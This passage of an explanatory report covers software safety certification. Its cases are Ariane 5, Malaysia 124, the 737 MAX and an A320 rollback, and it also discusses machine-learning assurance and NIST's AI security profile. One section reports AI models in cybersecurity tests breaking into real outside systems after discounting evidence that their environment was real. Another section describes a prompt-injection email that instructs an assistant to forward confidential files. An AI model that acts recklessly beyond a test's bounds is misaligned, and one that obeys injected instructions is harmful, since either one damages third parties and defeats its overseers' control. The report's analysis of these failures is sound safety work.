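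Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A variable related to that speed became too large for the program to convert to an integer, and the processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

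Engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for the speed variable on Ariane 4, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

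DO-178C's rule on changed use describes the check that was missing, although the standard did not govern the rocket. The check was whether the old software would do the same job under the same conditions, and a suitable test would have answered that. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Ariane 5 is therefore unusually strong evidence for re-examining unchanged software in a new setting, because the rerun supports the claim that a test would have caught the fault, which would otherwise rest on hindsight alone.

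The case offers less support for traceability. The board praised the completeness and traceability of the project's documents. A trace matrix could have shown a passing test for every requirement, because the trajectory was not a requirement. Reviewers lacked a link from the unprotected variables to the reasons for leaving them unprotected. Those reasons were not in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid them from outside reviewers.

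Having partners at several contractual levels jointly agree which variables to protect did not help either. The board recommended bringing in reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the planned checks had taken place.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124: a change that exposed an old fault

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up and rose from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet. Its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning sounded. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, flew the aircraft by hand and landed back at Perth.

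The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), traces the upset to a unit that measured the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. The fifth accelerometer failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers put out a zero, but this one put out a high value, and the software correctly stopped using it. The start-up routine did not check the memory that recorded the failure, so after a restart the software no longer treated the sensor as failed. When the sixth accelerometer failed four years later, the software stopped using it and went back to using the fifth.

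Every version of the software had contained this error, but in version -03 other functions happened to suppress it. The developers revised those functions in version -04, released in December 1998, to make workshop repairs easier. This removed the suppression, which they had not known about.

A change impact analysis might have caught the problem by following the connections from the revised functions to the logic that selected the sensors. Rerunning the old tests would not have caught it, because the manufacturers had tested all the features of the navigation software but never the sequence of a high-value failure, a restart and a second failure. The ATSB notes that the testing was limited to the original specification and requirements. The developers needed a requirement that a known faulty sensor stay excluded after a restart, and a test that made a sensor fail and then cycled the power.

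That is easier to see now than it was in 1998. The manufacturer's records contained only four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had produced erroneous output. The same software could have flown for decades without an upset.

A separate safeguard made the event less severe. The flight computer compared the unit's acceleration values with those from a backup unit and used the middle value. Boeing's engineers had concluded during development that the unit could not produce the errors this comparison was meant to catch, but Boeing kept the comparison. This is a good reason not to drop a check solely because an analysis has found that the fault cannot occur.

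On 29 August 2005, the FAA ordered airlines to return to version -03, which brought back a known fault. In April, the FAA had ordered them to replace -03 with -06 or -07 because -03 could display the wrong heading, according to the background to the August order, which Shore Guy (2005) posted on a pilots' forum in *777 Emergency AD*. In November, airlines received version -08, which removed the old error. This time the manufacturer's tests included failing several components and then restarting the unit.

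### Boeing 737 MAX: a function that outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX was a modified version of an older aircraft, with larger engines that affected how it handled. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS, as happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

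The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation agency, led it. The FAA did not ask for consensus, so the recommendations are a compilation of members' views.

#### Hazards that nobody reassessed

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable without it. The low-speed version could move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees at a time, roughly four times as far as the original.

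The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe this expansion. Boeing had also reused parts of the older 737's safety assessment without evaluating them sufficiently, including the assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading. On the older aircraft, such a reading could produce misleading warnings, but on the MAX it could also make the tail push the nose down while the pilots dealt with those warnings. The sensor had not changed, but MCAS had made the old evidence about sensor failures obsolete, much as the new filter constant did to the lock detector's timing results in the brake example.

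Boeing's use of an older trim rate made the new function, MCAS, look safer. Regulations required Boeing to show that pilots could control the aircraft after three seconds of unwanted stabiliser movement. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 degrees of movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so three seconds would have given 0.81 degrees, or 35% more.

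The other calculation concerned how often MCAS could fail dangerously. Boeing had classified the failure as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The safety assessment assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so MCAS itself needed a failure probability of only 1 in 10,000. According to the review team, the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose.

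The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the official rule for changed aircraft, which covers changed and affected areas much as change impact analysis does in DO-178C. The team concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how people would respond to them. It recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew.

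MCAS was also difficult to trace. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the older 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. FAA engineers could not have learned key details from Boeing's submissions, such as which sensor signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser.

#### Delegated approval and pressure

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to a unit of Boeing employees. It initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans, and that share later grew. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but then delegated those too.

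Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, some of whom may have been new to the job. The review team objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA's own oversight office had interviewed these employees, made a finding about undue pressure and required corrective action. Employees were supposed to try to resolve questions inside their unit before involving the FAA's specialists. If they contacted the FAA on a technical point, they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation, which made it hard to discreetly raise a problem that threatened the schedule.

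At Boeing, each system team both designed its system and assessed its safety. The review team could not determine whether an independent group coordinated the safety analysis. It recommended that manufacturers have such a group, with enough authority to influence the design.

The team believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This is a plausible judgment by experienced people, but it cannot be tested by repeating the MAX certification with a better-staffed FAA. The Ariane engineers, by contrast, reran their software with the right trajectory.

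#### The replies and the reforms

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the US Senate in October 2019 that the company had made mistakes. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA promised to consider each of the review's recommendations. In its own review of the aircraft, it also took up recommendations from US and Indonesian accident investigators and from a committee advising the Department of Transportation. That committee had been milder in January 2020, calling the certification system effective while recommending improvements.

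The first two safety issues the FAA listed were that MCAS relied on one sensor and could issue repeated commands. The redesigned software compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

A law passed the following month went beyond the protections for designees described earlier. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate certain safety findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. In 2024, the FAA also required large aircraft manufacturers to operate safety management systems, as the review team had suggested. Accident figures cannot yet show whether these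 reforms have helped.

### Airbus A320: back to the previous version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the US accident investigators' records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an entry by the French investigators, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and suggests that it happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that make the aircraft climb, descend and roll.

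Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to remove the computer's latest software standard, L104, before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) reported that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier standards were not affected, so airlines were to return to the previous one, L103+. EASA made this mandatory on the same day, 28 November, in Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E.

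Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might have needed work. It estimates the labour at three hours and $255 per aircraft. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft only needed the older software reloaded.

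This speed depended on a well-identified baseline. Airlines could find the affected computers by part number, and L103+ was an approved version with its own evidence and service record. But returning to it meant giving up whatever L104 had improved. The title of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* indicates that the withdrawn update was itself meant to protect against loss of control.

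Investigators have established less about the cause than Airbus's first alert might suggest. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still describes a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". The new directive lets airlines install later software standards as well as L103+, but keeps the ban on L104.

Experts also disagree about the source of the radiation. According to Asianet Newsable, Clive Dyer, a specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation that day was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft. He suspects a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Either type of radiation could flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

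Flipped bits are a familiar problem, and the main defence is majority voting between several computing channels. Software can also keep three copies of critical data. Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that L104 introduced a function that no other channel cross-checked and that had too little protection in software. Daniels calls this a guess, because Airbus has released no further details.

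If the guess is right, the engineers should have checked, as part of change impact analysis, what would happen if radiation corrupted each new piece of critical data. Evidence that the same hardware had tolerated radiation while running L103+ would not have been enough, because the hardware's tolerance depended partly on the software. Ordinary functional tests might not have exposed the weakness either, unless someone had deliberately corrupted the data.

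Responsibility for the evidence may also have been divided. According to the Greek news report *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* (Reporter.gr), Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question. A computer can meet its specification and still be unsafe with a particular program, so someone has to be responsible for assessing the two together.

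### An AI test connected to the real world

An unverified assumption also contributed to several incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

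The safety of such a test depends on its isolation. Testers can let a model attack everything it can reach in a closed environment because it harms nobody there, but if the environment has an open connection, the model can damage someone else's computers. Ariane's engineers had similarly relied on a limit that held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

Before each run, a tester could try to reach an outside machine from inside the test environment and record the result. Someone other than the person who configured the network should do this, for the same reason that DO-178C separates programmers from testers. Because a small configuration change can open a connection, the result should no longer count as valid after any change to the environment.

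Checking the network would have prevented the harm without correcting the models' behaviour. Anthropic judged that behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models and tests, whereas the ATSB is independent of the airlines and manufacturers it investigates. An outside investigator with access to the same records would provide a stronger check on these conclusions.

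## Attempts to certify machine learning

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 assume that engineers write down what the software must do and then write code that does it. In machine learning (ML), engineers instead collect examples and run a training program, which adjusts the weights of a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

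Suppose the brake team wants to tell pilots how slippery the runway is. Nobody has an exact formula for this, so the team records wheel speeds, brake pressures and measured runway friction for thousands of landings. It then trains a small neural network, a common kind of ML model, to estimate friction from the aircraft's own sensors.

### What stops working

The program that runs the network is short. For each layer, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. A reviewer can trace that code to a requirement to run the network, but cannot trace any single line of code or weight to the requirement that the estimate be accurate on a wet runway, because most weights contribute a little to every estimate.

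Structural coverage also loses its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve 100% coverage because the same few lines run for every input. Replacing every weight with a random number would not change the coverage report.

In ordinary software, coverage and upward trace links help to expose behaviour that no requirement calls for. If most of the wet landings in the training data came from one airport where the aircraft were unusually heavy, the network might learn to treat a heavy aircraft as a sign of a wet runway. Nothing in the code would reveal this, and tests that used data from the same airport would pass.

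Change impact analysis depends on finding parts that a change does not affect. If the team adds 200 landings and retrains the network, every weight may change. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed how widely such a change can affect language models.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" written with EUROCAE, assessed whether aviation's existing standards fit the way engineers develop ML. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, summarises the mismatch. The existing standards assume that people design software from requirements, that other people can read the design, and that the source code traces to functional requirements. An ML model's design comes from data, and people cannot directly understand it. The machine produces the most detailed level, which has no direct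 link to the intended function.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation's proposed replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the training process and show that the model performs well enough, including on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA describes these activities in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Conventional methods still apply to the system around the model and the software that runs it.

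The team first specifies the conditions in which the model has to work, its operational design domain. For the friction network, these might include speeds from 30 to 150 knots, temperatures from −20 to 45 °C and up to 3 millimetres of standing water. The ranges can depend on each other, since standing water is unlikely at −20 °C. Experts review the ranges, and the team traces them to the whole system's operating conditions. If the aircraft may land in conditions outside the model's domain, the system has to detect those conditions and stop relying on the model's estimate.

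The team then writes requirements for the data. EASA wants the requirements to cover the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, protection against corruption, and whether the data are complete and representative. A data set can be representative without being complete. If 98% of an airline's landings are on dry runways, a random sample of 1,000 landings will contain about 20 on wet ones, which may be too few to cover the range of water depths.

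The team divides the data into three sets, one to train the model, one to choose between versions of it, and one for the final test. The sets must be independent, for much the same reason that DO-178C separates coders from testers. If the team assigns individual sensor readings to the sets at random, readings taken a tenth of a second apart on the same landing will end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can then do well on the test by recognising landings it has already seen. The team should keep all the readings from one landing in the same set, and preferably all the landings from one airport. EASA expects strict independence for more critical functions but may accept some overlap for less critical ones.

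The team then has to test how well the model will do on new inputs. Suppose the requirement allows a badly wrong estimate on no more than 1% of landings. If the team tests the model on 299 randomly chosen landings and finds no bad estimate, it can be 95% confident that the requirement is met, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A million readings from 20 landings would be much weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that future landings resemble the sample, so it does not apply to a new aircraft type or an unfamiliar kind of ice.

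Finally, the team has to show that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained. Training takes place on powerful computers, and the avionics version may store its weights less precisely. Rounding could change an estimate from 0.302 to 0.298. If the display switches from "medium" to "poor" at 0.30, the pilot will see a different warning. Engineers call the property they need semantics preservation, the subject of *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). The team can run the same inputs through both versions and check that the outputs differ by no more than an agreed amount. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft aviation standard requires a check after integration, because tests of the separate software and hardware items cannot establish that the installed model matches the trained one.

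The resulting trace chain might look like this:

| Link | Example for the friction network |
|---|---|
| System requirement to model requirement | Warn of a slippery runway; estimate friction to within 0.05 |
| Model requirement to operating domain and data requirement | Up to 3 mm of water; at least 300 landings at each of three depths |
| Data requirement to data set | Version 6 of the training data, with the origin of each landing |
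| Data set to model | Training run 41, its settings and the resulting weights |
| Model requirement to test and result | Test set 3, which training run 41 never used |
| Trained model to deployed model | Comparison of outputs on the aircraft's computer |

An auditor can find gaps in this chain, such as a water depth with no landings. But the link from data set to model only records where the weights came from, not why they produce a particular estimate. In conventional software, by contrast, a reviewer can read the low-level requirement to learn what the code is supposed to do.

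Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires a team to qualify its training tools only if the team claims credit for the training process itself, and that EASA prefers evidence about the finished model. DO-178C treats compilers similarly.

### What aviation authorities will accept

EUROCAE and SAE are turning these activities into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. The committee's *WG-114* page on EUROCAE's site still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the supporting information and worked examples.

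The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE also excluded information security and set up a separate group to study it. A team that followed the standard would still need another method to deal with someone who deliberately corrupted the training data.

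EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present.

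| Document or authority | Status | Kind of AI | Software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, not a rule | Mainly supervised, trained before use | C and D at first |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised, trained before use | Initial limit on criticality |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised, trained before use | C and D |
| FAA | Case by case | Models that do not learn in service | Starting with low-criticality uses such as Level D |

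The FAA is sceptical of ED-324's emphasis on process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants more evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the friction network, an FAA engineer might ask how much the estimate changes if one wheel-speed reading is off by 1%, which even a perfect record of the data's origin would not show.

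### A cruise-altitude adviser and a sign reader

The clearest example in Bezzecchi and colleagues is a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results. They then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle unusual certification questions.

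Bezzecchi and colleagues identify no objective that the function failed to meet. Cofer works for Collins, so this is not an independent assessment, but there is also a simpler explanation. Level D does not require low-level requirements, trace links to source code or structural coverage, which are the items a neural network has most trouble supplying. If the same function were at Level C, the team would have 36 more objectives to meet, and the difficult ones would look roughly like this:

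| Evidence needed at Level C | What the network could offer |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from | A full description of the network, including its weights |
| Links between those and the high-level requirements | Not met for individual weights |
| Links between source code and low-level requirements | Met, because the code carries out the described calculation |
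| Tests of the low-level requirements | Met by comparing the code's results with the described calculation |
| Statement coverage | Met, but almost meaningless |

The team clearly fails to meet the objective in only one row. In the others, it can satisfy the objective's wording but miss most of its purpose. For example, tests of the low-level requirements would show that the computer multiplies correctly even if the network recommended a terrible altitude.

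In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), one of the studies cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues describe a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. They had already worked out how an ML system could comply at Level D, and they reached Level C by adding a second, dissimilar network. They could do this without supplying the missing trace links because, as described earlier, a backup can lower the level each part needs.

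The second network helps only when it makes different mistakes from the first, and the experiments described earlier give good reason not to assume that it will. A dirty or half-hidden sign is difficult for both. EASA may not accept the approach either, since it allows no reduction in level merely because an ML component is part of a larger system.

Other projects are under way. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency's AI manager later suggested approval of a system that detects other aircraft could come in early 2026. The examples in EASA's own concept paper only partly apply its guidance, so they do not show that a team can meet every objective.

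### Industrial systems and road vehicles

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly deals with AI. Its software tables mention AI as a way to correct faults and recommend against it at SIL 2 to 4. The draft third edition uses technology classes, an approach that ISO and IEC introduced in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) and are developing into requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree that a person can read might qualify.
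- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary confidence. A small neural network with a narrow operating domain might belong here.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in safety. The levels range from AI that makes decisions inside the safety function to AI that a barrier prevents from affecting safety at all. In between, AI can affect a safety function without being part of it. Suppose that in normal operation a neural network controls the temperature of the chemical reactor described earlier, and a conventional system with no AI shuts the reactor down in an emergency. If the network's poor control makes dangerous overheating twice as frequent, the shutdown system must reduce risk by a factor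 of 1,000 instead of 500, which puts it at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The classes apply in addition to the SIL. A Class II network inside a SIL 2 function still has to meet the SIL 2 target, and its class indicates how much the team will need to rely on new methods to justify it.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in the safety-related electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, and it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under the specification, the team turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI and its data, analyses why the outputs may fall short, and writes an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a pedestrian detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, the team may add more pictures taken at dusk, or a second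 sensor that does not depend on light.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of aviation's Level C limit. A neural network may be used in a function rated ASIL D, provided the carmaker can make the safety argument for it.

### Approving a change before making it

In aviation, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that learning must take place offline and that companies must introduce new models through controlled, documented changes. If the brake team retrained its friction network, it could probably keep some evidence:

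| Evidence | After retraining on 200 more landings |
|---|---|
| Operating domain and data requirements | Keep if the intended use is the same |
| Checks on the original data | Keep, but check the new landings and the balance of the whole set |
| Reviews and coverage of the code that runs the network | Keep if only the weights differ |
| All tests of the model's performance | Rerun |
| Comparison of trained and deployed models | Rerun |

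The last two rows contain the expensive evidence about behaviour. Keeping the first three avoids redoing documents and reviews, but a machine learning model has no equivalent of the distant, unaffected function whose old test results remain valid. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that approval does not automatically carry over to a different platform, even with the same weights, so a new computer also requires an impact analysis.

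The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices plan for such changes. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a three-part plan with the device. The first part describes each intended modification. The second gives the protocol for making it, covering data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

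For example, the plan for a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. The manufacturer could release the retrained version without a new submission only if it still found at least 90% of cases in a separate set of test images. Training the program to detect cancer would change its intended use and fall outside the plan.

This differs from the aviation rule that lets a company change a filter constant within a range it has already tested. The FDA authorises the plan before anyone has trained the new model, so the plan depends entirely on the test. Repeated use makes a test less reliable. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a company makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A sound plan would therefore limit how often the company can reuse the same test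 images, or require new ones.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

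These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the July 2026 law that amended the Act, and *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties will apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under the laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in the part of Annex I that covers aircraft and cars. The regulations for those products have to take the Act's requirements into account, which is why EASA is writing separate rules.

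Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure, but it resembles counting changed lines of code, which the FAA rejected as a way of classifying changes. The insecure-code fine-tuning described earlier took far less than a third of the original computing power and still changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

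### An extension of the old discipline, or a loss of it

Supporters see the new methods as an extension of existing practice. A team still starts from a safety assessment, writes requirements, keeps the test data away from the people and programs that build the model, and freezes a baseline. SAE International and EUROCAE argue that a deployed model is software like any other, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, data requirements serve some of the purposes that low-level requirements used to serve.

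Critics reply that the old methods let people examine the design as well as its behaviour. A reviewer could find the brake pulse at power-up by reading the code, even if no test triggered it, but nobody can tell from reading the friction network's parameters that it fails to distinguish weight from water. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decisions people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

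The critics are right that machine learning lacks a readable design, but how much this matters depends on the level. Without one, most of the evidence comes from sampling the model's behaviour, so the limits of testing apply again. Regulators normally allow a major failure condition, the kind that corresponds to Level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that by failure-free operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 aircraft could log in a year. A catastrophic condition would require the billions of hours calculated earlier. Aviation's ceiling at Level C is therefore sensible. Better interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read, would be one reason to raise it.

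The extension also depends on describing the operating domain. For the friction network, a team can list speeds, temperatures and water depths, then check whether its data cover them. For a general-purpose language model, the domain is any text someone might type, including text written to make the model misbehave. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* indicates that EASA's proposal leaves generative AI for later.

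## What security guidance for AI asks today

A company that deploys a general-purpose language model has no equivalent of DO-178C to follow, but it can find security guidance. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has drafted a profile for AI, and ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline requirements. Both documents touch on traceability, independence and change impact analysis, though less firmly than the safety standards do.

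### NIST's draft profile

A security profile takes a general framework and sets priorities for one kind of organisation or technology. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is a general framework of 106 outcomes, such as keeping tested backups of data, grouped under six functions. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, went through all 106 and added advice for AI in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI to protect other systems, and Thwart covers defending against attackers who use AI.

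Each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. The Secure column matters most to someone who has to show that a model is safe from attack. A count of its priorities gives this picture:

| Function | Purpose | Outcomes | Priority 1 under Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, policy and responsibilities | 31 | 6 |
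| Identify | Know the systems, the data and the risks | 21 | 6 |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | 22 | 7 |
| Detect | Find attacks | 11 | 2 |
| Respond | Act on incidents | 13 | 2 |
| Recover | Restore what an incident damaged | 8 | 0 |

Of the other 83 outcomes, 33 have priority 2 and 50 have priority 3.

These priorities rank outcomes against each other but do not grade systems by danger the way a software level or SIL does. The draft's examples of AI in use include a restaurant forecasting demand and a power grid balancing its load, and both start with the same 23 high priorities. An organisation may raise or lower a priority to suit its own risks, but the draft does not require the grid operator to do more than the restaurant. Megas and colleagues describe setting priorities as "a subjective exercise" that draws on observation and expert judgment.

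The draft is also early, and the next version may differ considerably. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January workshop raised governance problems and asked how stable the profile would be over time. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

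The page has "SI" in its title because a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. The December draft therefore still has "AI" in its title, and anyone searching for NIST's work has to try both terms. The new term is easy to misunderstand because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, while NIST's profile also covers search engines and scheduling programs. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that some agencies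 were still writing "AI" in December.

### Linking risks to controls and tests

The draft uses the word "traceability" in a different sense: "Organizations need traceability between AI systems and their actions." The advice is to give each AI system its own credentials, so that the logs record what it did. These logs help an investigator after an incident, but they do not show whether anyone tested a safeguard beforehand.

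The closest thing to a trace link is a reference from each outcome to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. A control is a specific safeguard or activity, such as restricting access or analysing a proposed change. The quality of these links varies. The outcome on managing changes references three controls, all relevant, while the outcome on learning from security tests references 40, including the policies on physical protection and storage media. NIST copied the links from an existing mapping for the general framework, so nobody chose them specifically for AI. They resemble the links that engineers in de la Vara's survey found too coarse to be useful.

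If a company's AI assistant reads and answers email, an attacker could send it a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. This is called prompt injection. Under the draft, the company should record this vulnerability, limit the assistant's permissions and learn from red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It could do all three without testing whether the limited permissions stop the attack. In a trace matrix, the missing test would leave an empty cell, but the draft has no column for tests or their results and does not ask companies to keep one.

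In the current profile, NIST does not ask companies to link each high-priority risk to a control, a test and a dated result. It could add this request, although a general profile cannot fairly be expected to contain a company's own test results.

The draft does better on the link between data and model. It gives high priority to an inventory of training data that records where the data came from and how the training program transformed them. It also calls for a record of when the company trained the model, the settings it used and the version of the data set. However, the draft lists this training record under Respond, as material to preserve after an incident, and by then it may no longer exist if the company has not already collected it.

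### Who does the testing

Megas and colleagues recommend red-team exercises and coordinated testing with the suppliers of models and data. Yet under Secure, they give learning from tests only priority 3, commenting that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They also advise buyers, before signing a contract, to make sure that suppliers are "performing their own due diligence" and to consider how open the suppliers are about their data, training and evaluation methods.

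A supplier that examines its own model is like the programmer who misread LLR-22 and then wrote the test for it. The draft does not specify how independent the tester must be from the developer, whereas IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 define degrees of independence. It mentions "separation of duties", but in an outcome about access permissions.

### What a change triggers

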